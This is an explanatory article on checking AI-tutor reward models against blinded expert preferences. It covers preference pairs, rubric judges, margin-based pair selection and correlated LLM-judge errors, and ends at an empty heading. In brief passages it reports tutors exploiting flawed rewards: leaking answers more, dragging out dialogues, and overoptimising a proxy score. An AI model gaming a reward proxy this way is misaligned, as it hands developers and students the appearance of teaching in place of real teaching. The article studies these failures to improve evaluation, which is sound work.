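# Checking a tutoring reward model against blinded expert preferences

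## How reward models are used to train AI tutors

An AI tutor is a program, nearly always a large language model (LLM), that teaches a student through conversation. Developers increasingly train these tutors by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces teaching dialogues, an automatic scorer rates each one, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring dialogues more likely. A scorer meant to measure teaching quality is called a pedagogical reward model. Training pushes the tutor towards whatever scores highly, so the scores need to match experienced teachers' judgments of good teaching. One way to check is to show teachers pairs of dialogues without revealing which system produced them, then compare the teachers' choices with the reward model's scores.

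Language models need special training to tutor because their ordinary training teaches them to answer questions. Their typical fault as tutors is answer leakage, which means giving away the solution, or the decisive step, before the student has had a chance to reason. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, when prompted to act as a tutor, leaked the solution in 35.2% of simulated dialogues. Some newer models do much better. In tests by Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 5% of dialogues, though the small open model Qwen3-14B did so in 98%. Simply training a model to imitate tutoring transcripts can make it worse at mathematics. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried it, the model's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 75.4% to 66.0%. Their reinforcement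 learning mostly avoided this loss.

### The training loop

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues built an early example of the approach, a system that later work calls TutorRL. Each round of training starts with a mathematics problem that has a known numerical answer. The tutor, a 7-billion-parameter model, works through the problem with a simulated student, a second language model whose weights stay fixed. Sometimes the student opens with an attempt, right or wrong, and sometimes the tutor opens. The dialogue ends when the tutor closes it or after 16 turns. The program runs eight conversations on the same problem, which differ because both models choose their words partly at random. Each conversation gets a single score at the end.

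The eight scores matter only in relation to one another. TutorRL uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a dialogue's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the best dialogue has an advantage of +1.6, the worst has −1.6, and the two that scored 0.5 have zero. The algorithm makes the tutor's words more probable in above-average dialogues and less probable in below-average ones, in proportion to the advantage. It leaves out the student's turns because only the tutor is learning. All the tutor's turns in a dialogue get the same advantage, so a clumsy question in a good conversation also becomes more probable, and such errors average out only over many repetitions.

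Adding ten points to the scores of all eight dialogues leaves every advantage unchanged. A reward model can therefore score dialogues far too high overall and still train a good tutor, provided it correctly ranks dialogues on the same problem. So the natural way to test a reward model is to compare two dialogues on one problem, rather than give each a mark out of ten.

Using real students to train a tutor would be impractical. TutorRL had 10,000 training problems, and eight dialogues for each would make 80,000 conversations in a single pass. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes the usual substitute, a language model that writes the student's next utterance at every turn. It receives the problem, the dialogue so far and a prompt, sometimes with a description of the student's persona. The weakness of this method is that the simulated student may not behave like a real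 one. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators against records of real learners. In chess, GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate a particular player predicted that player's move 23% of the time, while a simulator trained on players' records did so 51% of the time. Experts also rated a chess tutor trained against the record-based simulator more highly than one trained against the prompted GPT-5.4, so the choice of simulated student affects the tutor.

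### Where the score comes from

Suppose a student writes 2/3 + 1/4 = 3/7, adding the numerators and denominators separately. Reply A tells the student that the sum is 11/12. Reply B asks what the denominators, 3 and 4, mean. Neither reply contains a mathematical error, but A leaves the student nothing to work out. A reward model might give A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.8. To produce such scores, developers mainly train a scorer on people's choices between replies, have an LLM apply a written rubric, or test whether the student can solve problems afterwards.

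**Preference pairs.** A preference pair consists of two replies, or two whole dialogues, for the same problem and student, together with a record of which one a judge picked. The scorer is a language model with a single number as its output, and training adjusts it until the picked replies tend to get the higher numbers. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices. If s_A and s_B are the two scores, then

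P(A over B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where P(A over B) is the probability that a judge picks A. In the fractions example the difference is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which gives A a 38% chance and B the remaining 62%. The gap of 0.5 between the scores is the margin. With a margin of zero the odds are even, and with a margin of 3 the higher-scoring reply has about a 95% chance. During training the scorer pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual choice. That comes to 0.47 if the judge picked B and 0.97 if the judge picked A, so surprises move the scores more than confirmations do.

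Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *PERSA*, trained a scorer of this type on pairs of feedback in which the winner was one that a particular professor had written or favoured. They then used the scorer as the reward for a model that comments on students' computer programs in that professor's style, writing single pieces of feedback rather than holding a conversation. Reinforcement learning trained the model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A scorer like this learns whatever separates the winners from the losers, which in PERSA deliberately included tone and phrasing. A scorer for a mathematics tutor could also learn features that nobody intended. If the replies that teachers picked tended to be longer, for example, it may learn to reward length. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*,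 tried to limit this problem by generating pairs that differ mainly in one respect, such as a reply and a revision that points out the student's mistake more clearly.

**An LLM judge with a rubric** reads the complete dialogue and scores it against written criteria. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their tutor this way in *PEARL*. Their judge receives the problem, the reference solution, the dialogue and information about what the student knows. It scores eight dimensions: accuracy, control of answer leakage, completeness, cognitive load, Socratic guidance (teaching by questions), metacognition (getting students to reflect on their own reasoning), adaptivity and emotional support. A dialogue that stops before the teaching is complete gets zero on all eight.

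Adding up the eight scores would let the dimensions that vary most outweigh the rest. PEARL therefore computes a separate advantage for each dimension within the group of eight dialogues, then averages the eight advantages. Scoring the whole conversation also lets the judge consider timing. PEARL's rubric defines leakage as giving the answer prematurely, so reply A would lose marks as a first response to 3/7 but might be acceptable after the student had made several honest attempts and was still stuck.

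**The student's later success.** TutorRL has the simulated student attempt the problem again several times after the dialogue and takes the share of correct answers, the solve rate. On its own this rewards telling, because the tutor's words are still in front of the student. After reply A, the student only has to copy 11/12. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore brought in LLM judges to look for leakage and unhelpfulness. If any judgement goes against the dialogue, the reward falls by a fixed penalty, λ:

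reward = solve rate, if every judgement is favourable
reward = solve rate − λ, otherwise

In a hypothetical case, a dialogue built on reply A, which tells the student the answer, ends with a solve rate of 0.9 and a rejection, while one built on reply B ends with a solve rate of 0.6 and no rejection. Reply A scores higher when λ is zero, and reply B scores higher when λ is above 0.3. Similarly, in the real experiment, training with no penalty raised leakage from 29.3% of test dialogues to 89.5%. With λ at 1.5, leakage fell to 5.4%, but the student's solve rate improved by only 21.2 percentage points, compared with 36.2 without the penalty.

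EDUARDO, the more recent system of Macina and colleagues, instead tests the student on a new variant of the problem. The student sees only its own side of the earlier dialogue, so having heard "11/12" doesn't help it solve 3/5 + 1/6. An LLM judge still checks for errors and for solutions the tutor gave away, and a dialogue that fails either check gets a fixed penalty instead of its reward. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original problem as the test but adds a checker that blocks any tutor turn containing the final answer before it reaches the student.

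Developers choose among these rewards partly on practical grounds. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey that coded 88 studies, frequent scores during a dialogue are easy to learn from but also easy to game, while outcomes at the end reflect learning more closely but are noisy and depend on the simulator. TutorRL and EDUARDO both give a single score after the dialogue ends.

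### Why the score needs a check

Developers want a tutor that helps real students understand fractions, but the training algorithm receives a score, such as 0.8, as a proxy for that goal. The tutor learns from this score, including where it fails to reflect students' understanding. Adak and colleagues count whatever produces the score, including a simulated student, as "part of the method, not a neutral instrument".

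EDUARDO provides an example of such a gap. Macina and colleagues trained one small tutor with the checks for errors and handed-over solutions, and another without them. Simulated students gained nearly as much on the new problems from either tutor, 0.25 with the checks and 0.23 without, so the two would look about equal on the learning score alone. But the tutor trained without the checks handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% for the other. Each version was trained only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance.

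PEARL's rubric had a different gap, in that it penalised long dialogues too little. When reinforcement learning began, the tutor's average score on the rubric rose from 81.5 to 88.6, but its dialogues grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. Chang and colleagues had to add a penalty on the number of turns, which brought the final length down to 6.9 rounds. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports another side effect. With a learned educational-quality score as the only reward, a small model beat its untrained version on pedagogical quality in 77.7% of comparisons, but on following instructions in only 40.5%. That pattern would fit overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the score while the quality behind it stalls or falls, although the experiment did not establish the cause.

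Researchers often check a reward model against labels from another language model. This is cheap, but the reward model has often been trained on labels from that same model. Chang and colleagues trained PEARL's judge on 803,000 examples labelled by Gemini-3-Pro. On examples set aside from training, the judge matched Gemini-3-Pro's labels 88.36% of the time on average. That figure measures how well the judge copies Gemini-3-Pro. If Gemini-3-Pro overrates cheerful, wordy tutors, a faithful copy will too, and the test will count the shared bias as a success. Chang and colleagues call agreement with automatic annotations insufficient, and they also compared the judge with experienced teachers.

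Language models used as annotators can disagree with people about which tutor reply is better. Petukhova and Kochmar had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro choose between tutor replies in 337 pairs that people had already labelled. The models matched the human choice in 58% to 66% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. A reward model that perfectly copied the best of them would agree with its annotator on every pair but with people on only 66%.

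Pooling the three models barely helped, bringing them to 67%. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote should have reached about 72%, so they probably erred on many of the same pairs. The models are now old, the pairs were skewed towards close calls, and the human labellers had degrees in computer science or language processing and were not necessarily teachers. Today's models may well do better, but finding out would require asking people.

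A held-out check compares the reward model's scores with expert preferences on pairs of dialogues that played no part in training or tuning the model. Tuning is easier to overlook than training. If developers reworded the rubric until the judge did well on a set of pairs, that set is no longer held out, even though the model never trained on it. The experts provide a standard that does not come from the annotator model. Experienced teachers compare the two dialogues in each pair, and their final recorded choice is the expert label. The reward model scores the same two dialogues separately.

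The simplest summary is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the reply the experts chose. If that happens in 150 pairs out of 200, agreement is 75%. In the fractions example, experts who choose reply B agree with the reward model, which scored B at 0.8 and the other reply at 0.3. The 62% from the Bradley–Terry formula is a forecast for that one pair. Pairwise agreement ignores this forecast and counts only which score is higher, so scores of 0.80 and 0.79 would have counted the same. A win rate, by contrast, compares two tutors. Xu and colleagues report that people preferred their trained tutor to the original model in 79.6% of comparisons, but this doesn't show how well their reward model agrees with experts, because a tutor can improve even when trained with a rather poor reward model.

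Leaving ties aside, a scorer that picked at random would agree with the experts on about 50% of pairs, whatever the experts had chosen. A scorer can beat that level without understanding much about teaching. For example, a rule that always picked the reply with a question mark would agree with the experts on reply B, and perhaps on many other pairs.

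## Deciding what experts judge and by what standard

Comparing the reward model with expert preferences will reveal the question-mark rule only if the experts can tell when a tutor shouldn't ask a question. That depends first on how much of the dialogue they read.

### A single reply or a whole dialogue

In Reply B of the fractions example, the tutor asks the student who wrote 3/7 what the denominators 3 and 4 mean. Suppose the student has already explained that they stand for thirds and quarters, and has just asked how to turn them into pieces of the same size. The tutor would then be ignoring the student's question. An expert who saw only the problem and the reply would probably approve of it as good teaching, but one who had read the earlier turns would not.

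An expert can notice some faults only by reading the whole dialogue. For example, suppose reply B goes well, and the tutor then asks what 3 × 4 is, what 2 × 4 is, what 1 × 3 is and what 8 + 3 is. The student answers every question correctly and arrives at 11/12. No single question reveals much of the solution, but the tutor has made all the decisions, including the choice of 12 as the common denominator, and the student has practised only times tables and one addition.

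*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models as tutors in single exchanges and in longer conversations. The average rate of pedagogical failure across the models was 17.7% in the first format and 77.8% in the second. Length alone can't explain that gap, because the two formats used different measures and the longer conversations followed a script in which the student pushed the tutor step by step towards a particular failure. Still, a tutor that passes on single replies may fail under sustained pressure.

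Whole dialogues are harder to judge, though. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, a report on building and evaluating an early AI tutor at Google, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) found that rating single turns takes less mental effort and suits less expert raters, while rating conversations can capture deeper aspects of teaching but needs people who know pedagogy. Dialogues also give the experimenter less control than pairs of replies to the same message, because the student's messages soon differ as well as the tutor's. One tutor may then look better because its student happened to cooperate. Jurenka and colleagues had raters flag conversations in which the learner typed gibberish or barely took part, and left those out of the analysis.

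Xu and colleagues took 80 real tutoring conversations and wrote four versions of the student's last message in each, with each version asking for a different kind of help, such as breaking the problem into smaller goals. 96 teachers compared short replies from the trained tutor and the original model. By majority vote, they preferred the trained tutor's reply in 270 of the 320 pairs and the original model's in 34. This is good evidence that the trained tutor follows a request in its next message, but weak evidence about whether it would keep doing so for ten more turns.

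What the reward model scores should determine what experts judge. PEARL's judge scores complete dialogues and gives zero to any that stop early, so testing it on isolated replies could produce many zeros. Petukhova and Kochmar's scorer rates one reply at a time, so pairs of replies are a suitable test for it.

Some researchers combine the two units. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) labels each tutor turn on five points, including answer leakage, and converts the labels into rates for the dialogue. It uses the full transcript to separately measure the length of the tutor's turns and the shares of words spoken by tutor and student. Rates are convenient but lose the order of events. A tutor that gives the answer in the first of ten turns has the same leakage rate as one that gives it in the tenth, after nine attempts by the student.

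### One preference or several dimensions

An expert comparing two dialogues can answer one overall question, such as which tutor taught better, or a separate question about each quality. The overall question is closer to what reinforcement learning uses, because training depends on which dialogue should score higher. But the answer doesn't show why the expert chose that dialogue. Experts and the reward model may prefer the same one for different reasons, the experts because the tutor handled the student's mistake carefully and the model because the tone was cheerful.

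An average score can hide large differences on individual dimensions. Chang and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro score several tutors on PEARL's eight dimensions. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 90.4 and the PEARL tutor 84.2, but on metacognition Gemini-3-Flash scored 57.8 and the PEARL tutor 82.6. Anyone who mainly wanted students to reflect on their reasoning would rank the PEARL tutor above Gemini-3-Flash.

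Asking about each quality separately can also reveal disagreements between human and automatic judges that a question about overall preference would miss. *PATS* (2026) compared a tutor that adapts its teaching strategy to the student's personality with simpler tutors. Teachers and language-model judges both favoured the adaptive tutor overall. When judging whether the tutor was proactive, the teachers gave it 75% of wins, while the models gave it between 45% and 65%.

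Yet a reward model could agree with experts on every dimension and still rank dialogues wrongly. Suppose one tutor is warmer and easier to follow but tells the student to use twelfths, while another is brisker and lets the student find the common denominator. The experts and the reward model agree that the first tutor is better on emotional support and cognitive load, and the second on leakage. With equal weights, the first wins two to one. But the experts may prefer the second because they care more about leakage than about the other two dimensions combined. PEARL weights its eight dimensions equally by default, and testing that choice requires asking experts which dialogue they prefer overall.

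So it makes sense to ask experts both to rate specific qualities and to give an overall preference, and several studies do. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), a later study by Google's LearnLM team, had experts rate each conversation on 25 statements, such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly", before asking which tutor demonstrated better tutoring. In *PIVOT* (2026), a study of controls for steering an AI tutor, participants rated nine statements, then chose the conversation they preferred or "No preference" and explained why in writing. These written reasons can help developers tell whether a disagreement came from the tutor giving away an answer or from an irritating emoji.

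Experts who have just rated 25 statements will probably have them in mind when they choose a winner. If the reward model uses the same criteria, some of its agreement with the experts may come from the questionnaire. Asking for the overall preference first would avoid this, though experts might then choose more hastily.

A related decision is whether to give experts the reward model's rubric. Experts who apply PEARL's definition of leakage can show whether the judge applies it correctly, but they need to judge by their own standards to show whether the definition itself is good. Jurenka and colleagues gave raters of single turns detailed descriptions of each quality, with good and bad examples, which should make answers more consistent. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues gave the teachers who labelled tutoring transcripts only brief definitions and had them write their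 judgments in their own words, to see how interpretations varied.

### Ranking what matters in a reply

Petukhova and Kochmar first guessed how much weight to give each quality of a tutor's reply, then checked the weights against people's judgments. They used MRBench, a collection of tutor replies to students' mathematical mistakes, which they had helped create and which has labels for eight qualities. Locating the mistake, giving guidance and being coherent each counted for up to 1 point. Identifying that a mistake existed counted for 0.5, not revealing the answer for 0.25 and an encouraging tone for 0.05. The highest possible total was 4.55.

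Four annotators then each compared replies from ten dialogues, five of which were common to all four. They judged every pair whose totals were within 0.5 of each other, about ten per dialogue, and a few pairs with larger gaps. For each pair, they picked the better reply or marked the two as equally good or equally poor.

One dialogue shows why the totals ranked replies wrongly. A student said that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. One reply reminded the student to multiply before adding and suggested trying again, and it earned the full 4.55. The other said only "Great try! What was your first step?" It lost 0.25 for not clearly identifying the mistake and 1 for not locating it, so it scored 3.30. The annotators preferred the second reply because it got the student to retrace the reasoning. Under the labels, not locating the mistake counted as a fault, but here it was part of the teaching method.

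After the first round the annotators discussed their choices and agreed on an order of importance:

1. The reply is factually correct, doesn't contradict what the student has rightly said, and contains no nonsense.
2. It makes clear, directly or indirectly, that there is a mistake and where.
3. It guides the student step by step and gives the student something to do.
4. It addresses the student's actual misunderstanding.
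5. It doesn't reveal the final answer.
6. It is clear and connects with what the student said.

Withholding the final answer comes only fifth, which may surprise readers familiar with TutorRL's penalties for leaking it. The third item, step-by-step guidance, already covers part of this because it means not handing over the solution. The annotators also considered it better to give the solution once guidance has failed, an exception that a fixed penalty for revealing the answer doesn't allow for.

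The ranking is useful as a first draft of the questions to put to teachers, but it can't replace their answers and shouldn't be given too much weight. It came out of a discussion among four people, with no statistical estimate of how much each quality affected their choices. They also didn't follow it strictly, because a strict reading of the second item would seem to favour the reminder about multiplication over the question about the first step. The four were not necessarily teachers, and Petukhova and Kochmar say that teachers with other philosophies, or students of different ages, might order the qualities differently.

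### Who judges, and what they see

Published studies use "expert" for different kinds of people. Zhang and colleagues recruited 27 annotators, all with more than three years' experience of teaching mathematics and 14 with more than ten. They included classroom teachers, full-time tutors, teacher coaches and former principals, and each passed a trial task before being hired. *LearnLM* (2024) used 228 people with advanced degrees and at least two years of tutoring. *PATS* hired educators through Prolific, an online recruitment platform for studies. Someone with a computer science degree can spot a wrong calculation, but a teacher is more likely to recognise that 3/7 comes from treating a fraction as two separate whole numbers, and to know which questions tend to help.

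Jurenka and colleagues divided fact-checking among three groups. General participants first removed gibberish and other unusable messages, a second group picked out the messages with claims that a web search could verify, and people with subject knowledge then looked those claims up. Developers could divide the work similarly to save teachers' time for the questions that only teachers can answer.

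Qualified teachers may judge tutoring differently depending on whether they play the student or read the conversation afterwards. In the LearnLM arena, 189 educators played students in 49 written scenarios, talking to two models one after the other. A second group of 206 experts then read the conversations. The team separated the jobs because playing a convincing student can conflict with judging the teaching. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o tied for first place when the role-players chose the conversation in which they had better achieved their learning goal. Gemini alone came first when the second group chose the tutor that had better helped the student achieve that goal.

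Both groups were educators considering the same conversations. The likely explanation is that help feels good to receive even when it teaches little. One role-player wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", and then condemned it as a tutor. The result isn't conclusive, because the groups contained different people and a company was testing its own product. But it suggests that instructions to experts should specify whose point of view to take, as should instructions to language models used as annotators. In their most successful prompt, Petukhova and Kochmar told the models to take the student's point of view, from which the arena's educators saw no difference between the top two tutors.

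Experts also need enough information to judge the tutoring. In *LearnLM*, they had a short training session and read the scenario. They filled in a questionnaire after reading each of two transcripts, then compared the two. The scenarios in the later arena gave the topic, the student's goal and a description of the student. Without the goal, an expert can't easily tell whether a quick answer is poor tutoring or what a student revising the night before an exam needs.

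For a held-out check, it is safest to start by showing experts the same information the reward model receives. For PEARL, that would include the reference solution and the information about what the simulated student knows. If the student is described as unable to find common denominators, the judge can mark down a tutor that skips the topic. An expert who reads only the transcript may see nothing wrong, and would then disagree with the judge because they were given different information.

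PEARL's tutor sees the problem and the dialogue but not the student profile, which records what the student knows. An expert who has read the profile may blame the tutor for missing something it was not shown, which is fair only if a good tutor would have found it out by asking. The instructions should state whether experts are judging the tutor's decisions given what it knew, or how well the dialogue suited the student.

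### When more than one move is right

In 2024 Jurenka and colleagues considered reinforcement learning the most promising way to train a tutor, but they had not yet used it, partly because they had no reward model. They expected preferences about teaching to be difficult to collect. Raters already disagree about ordinary chatbot replies, and good teaching is harder to define because several moves are often equally valid. It also wasn't clear whether to ask learners, educators or both, or how to combine the two groups' answers. As far as they knew, nobody had yet collected human preferences for pedagogy in this way.

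A disagreement among Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators gives an example of equally valid tutoring moves. A driver has 120 miles to cover in an hour and a half and spends the first 30 minutes at 60 miles per hour. The student thinks the driver can continue at 60, but the remaining 90 miles must be covered in one hour. One reply asked whether driving at 60 for the whole trip would get the driver home on time. The other pointed out that only an hour was left and asked how that changed the required speed. Three annotators preferred the first because it let the student discover the contradiction, and one preferred the second because it was more direct. A confident student might gain more from the first and a discouraged one from the second. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the minority vote as an error or to mark a reward model wrong for scoring the second reply higher. An option such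 as "both are equally good" lets experts record that they see little difference in quality.

Jurenka and colleagues ran into a related problem with their own rubric. Early versions of their tutor asked so many questions that learners became frustrated, so the team trained later versions to hold back less. Raters then scored the tutor higher on not asking too many questions and lower on not giving away answers too quickly. The two goals conflict, and raters can't tell from a rubric that contains both which matters more at a given moment. The arena's 25 statements include a similar pair: that the tutor doesn't give answers too quickly, and that it doesn't withhold information unproductively.

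One remedy was to ask raters two questions about each tutor message: whether the tutor *should* make a particular move at that point, such as identifying a mistake, and then whether it had. This way, a tutor wasn't penalised for not correcting a student who had made no mistake. In the arena's simpler version, experts could choose "Not applicable", but had to say whether the behaviour would have made no sense or the tutor had had no opportunity for it. About three experts on average judged each match-up there, so that no single teacher's taste decided it. The underlying difficulty remains, because experts can still have good reasons for choosing differently.

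Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, TutorMoments, around the first half of that question, what the moment calls for. Teachers read transcripts of real one-to-one sessions with students in grades 2 to 7 and marked points where the tutor made the work more accessible or demanded harder thinking, or should have done so. Several teachers then described each situation, what the tutor did and how it turned out. A language model converted their descriptions into labels, and disagreements were settled by majority. Where more than one teacher gave a view, they all agreed in 68% of cases on whether support was appropriate, and in 63% on whether harder thinking was.

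One teacher, for example, commented on a tutor who led a student through a new problem with guiding questions even though the student had said that no help was needed. Guiding questions score well on most rubrics, but the teacher called these over-scaffolding, meaning support that takes away thinking the student could have done, and noted that the tutor never learned what the student understood. In the fractions example, reply B would be just as misplaced for a student who had already added several pairs of fractions correctly. Asking that student to explain why 3/7 can't be right would demand more. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview* observes that most tutoring benchmarks reward a single behaviour in every situation, such as never giving away the answer.

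The benchmark restarts each session at the marked point, with one language model as the tutor and another as the student. It runs for three tutor turns and two student turns, because a strategy such as breaking a problem into steps rarely fits into one message. The final set has 520 moments, half calling for support and half for harder thinking. When GPT-5.5 was told only to tutor well, it gave suitable support in 26.9% of the moments that called for it and suitably demanded harder thinking in 4.6% of the others. With a longer prompt that explained the trade-off, those figures rose to 77.3% and 53.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 61.5% to 85.8% on support and from 20.8% to 83.1% on harder thinking. The exact percentages are unreliable, because Claude Opus 4.8 was also the scorer and often disagreed with teachers about whether a tutor had demanded harder thinking. Still, the improvement from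 the longer prompt is too large and too consistent across the seven models to dismiss.

Before the researchers balanced the set, it contained 738 moments that called for support and 260 that called for harder thinking. Suppose each moment supplied one preference pair, with a more supportive reply and a more demanding one, and teachers always chose the reply that fitted the moment. A reward model that always preferred the supportive reply would agree with the teachers on 74% of the pairs without using the dialogue. On the balanced set of 520 moments, it would agree with them on 50%.

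## Selecting the pairs, and what changes when a model selects them

The gap in quality between the two dialogues in a pair also affects agreement. Most teachers and capable reward models can tell an excellent dialogue from a terrible one, but two decent dialogues are harder to separate. Developers can therefore get a higher agreement rate from the same reward model and the same experts by choosing pairs whose dialogues differ more in quality. Chang and colleagues checked PEARL's reward model on two differently chosen sets of pairs, and it agreed with experienced teachers on 90% of the first set and 82% of the second.

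### PEARL's two checks

Chang and colleagues built PEARL's reward model, an LLM judge, by training the open model Qwen3-32B on labels from Gemini-3-Pro. Gemini-3-Pro scored dialogues from various tutor models and simulated students, and explained its scores in writing. Chang and colleagues filtered out noisy and inconsistent labels before training. On held-out examples, the judge's agreement with Gemini-3-Pro ranged from 79% to 97%, depending on the dimension.

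Nearly all of the judge's ability to rank dialogues seems to come from those labels. Without the extra training on them, Qwen3-32B agreed with teachers on only 54.7% of the pairs in the later check, little better than guessing. The training that improved the judge could also have taught it Gemini-3-Pro's mistakes.

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Chang and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro's scores to choose 100 high-margin pairs, in which one dialogue scored well above the other. Expert teachers labelled these pairs, and the reward model agreed with them on 90%. Gemini-3-Pro, whose scores determined the test pairs, had also supplied the reward model's training labels.

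For a later version, Chang and colleagues sampled 300 pairs at random. Both dialogues in each pair involved the same problem and the same type of simulated student. Two experienced teachers independently judged every pair, using the problem, the reference solution, the student profile and the anonymised dialogues, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a newer model from the same family, also scored the dialogues, but the team used its scores only to sort the pairs into low, medium and high margins.

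They say they randomised the order of the dialogues when teachers compared PEARL's tutor with other tutors, but not whether they did so for these 300 pairs. They also do not give the score gaps that divide the three groups, say whether teachers could declare a tie, or name the tutors that produced the dialogues. The last omission matters most here, because pairing strong tutors with weak ones would produce many easy comparisons.

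They published percentages for the three groups without the number of pairs in each, but the numbers can be worked out:

| Margin under Gemini-3.1-Pro | Agreement | Implied number of pairs | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69.3% | 75 | 52 |
| Medium | 76.5% | 102 | 78 |
| High | 94.3% | 123 | 116 |
| All | 82.0% | 300 | 246 |

The same group sizes reproduce the percentages for the six other models tested on these pairs, so the sizes are almost certainly right. High-margin pairs were the largest group, at 41% of the sample.

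If Chang and colleagues had kept only the high-margin pairs, as in their first check, they would have reported 94.3% instead of 82.0%, with the same reward model and the same teachers. The figure to compare with the original 90% is therefore 94.3%, and since each is based on only about 100 pairs, chance could easily explain the difference. The drop from 90% to 82% is not evidence that the reward model got worse.

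### Why a model's selection raises agreement

Selecting by margin raises agreement partly because the pairs are easier and partly because the selector and the reward model may make the same mistakes. A made-up example separates the two effects. Let d be the true difference in quality between the dialogues in a pair, and suppose that each model's margin is d plus an error:

selector's margin = d + e_S

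reward model's margin = d + e_R

d is 1 in half the pairs and 3 in the other half. The experts always choose the better dialogue in each pair. Each model's error is −2 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and +2 a quarter of the time. When a model's margin is negative, it ranks the worse dialogue higher.

| True difference | Error | Margin | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 12.5% |
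| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | +2 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | +2 | 5 | 12.5% |

The reward model picks the wrong dialogue only when the true difference is 1 and its error is −2, so it agrees with the experts on 87.5% of pairs in a random sample.

Now suppose the selector keeps only pairs to which it gives a margin of 3 or more in either direction. That is half of all pairs, and three-quarters of those have a true difference of 3, which the reward model never gets wrong. If the reward model's errors are independent of the selector's, it gets a quarter of the other kept pairs wrong. Agreement then rises to 93.75% because the kept pairs are easier, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

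If the reward model makes exactly the same errors as the selector, agreement rises to 100%. Every pair that the reward model would get wrong also has a margin of −1 under the selector, so the selector discards it before the experts can see it.

In practice the overlap would be partial. If Gemini-3-Pro and the reward model both slightly overrate wordy tutors, they may rate a wordy tutor just above a brisk one that is a little better. Because the margin is small, the teachers never see the pair.

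Some shared mistakes survive selection. If both models had an error of −5 on a pair with a true difference of 1, the margin would be −4, so the selector would keep the pair and the experts would catch the mistake. A high-margin check can therefore find the reward model's most confident mistakes but miss cases in which a moderate bias reverses the ranking.

#### How much do language models share errors?

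Several studies have measured how far language models make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine LLM judges gave the wrong label on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened less than once. A standard formula converts the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2.

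*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or the prompt didn't remove the overlap in their errors. Judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. PEARL's reward model and Gemini-3-Pro are different models, but the reward model was trained on Gemini-3-Pro's labels, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

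Shared errors can also distort results when one model grades another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. The judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

Two responses that a language model scores far apart may also seem close to a teacher. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLM judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On how well an answer did its task, the models agreed with people 88% as closely as people agreed with one another. On two more subjective scales, the figures were 58% and 66%. Judging whether a tutor should have waited another turn before helping seems closer to those subjective scales than to checking a fact.

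#### Which effect matters more in PEARL?

Easier pairs probably account for most of the rise in PEARL's results. GPT-5.1, which was not used to label PEARL's training data, agreed with the teachers on 68.0% of low-margin pairs and 90.2% of high-margin ones. That increase of 22 points is close to the 25 for PEARL's reward model, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Shared errors may also have contributed, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini probably have some in common too.

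Experiments in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) also suggest that wide margins make ranking easier. The researchers kept the order of a set of responses but spaced their scores evenly, so that no two were very close. Scorers trained on comparisons generated from the evenly spaced scores ranked the responses more accurately, particularly when training data were scarce. The benefit was largest for the pairs with the smallest margins. The explanation is the same as in the made-up example, where a moderate error can reverse a small difference but not a large one.

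In the later PEARL check, Gemini-3.1-Pro didn't select the pairs, so its errors can't have affected the overall 82.0%. They can still affect the figures for each group, because Gemini-3.1-Pro determined which pairs counted as high-margin. A pair on which it and the reward model shared a moderate bias would probably land in the low-margin group, which would raise the high-margin figure and lower the low-margin one.

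### The case for high-margin pairs

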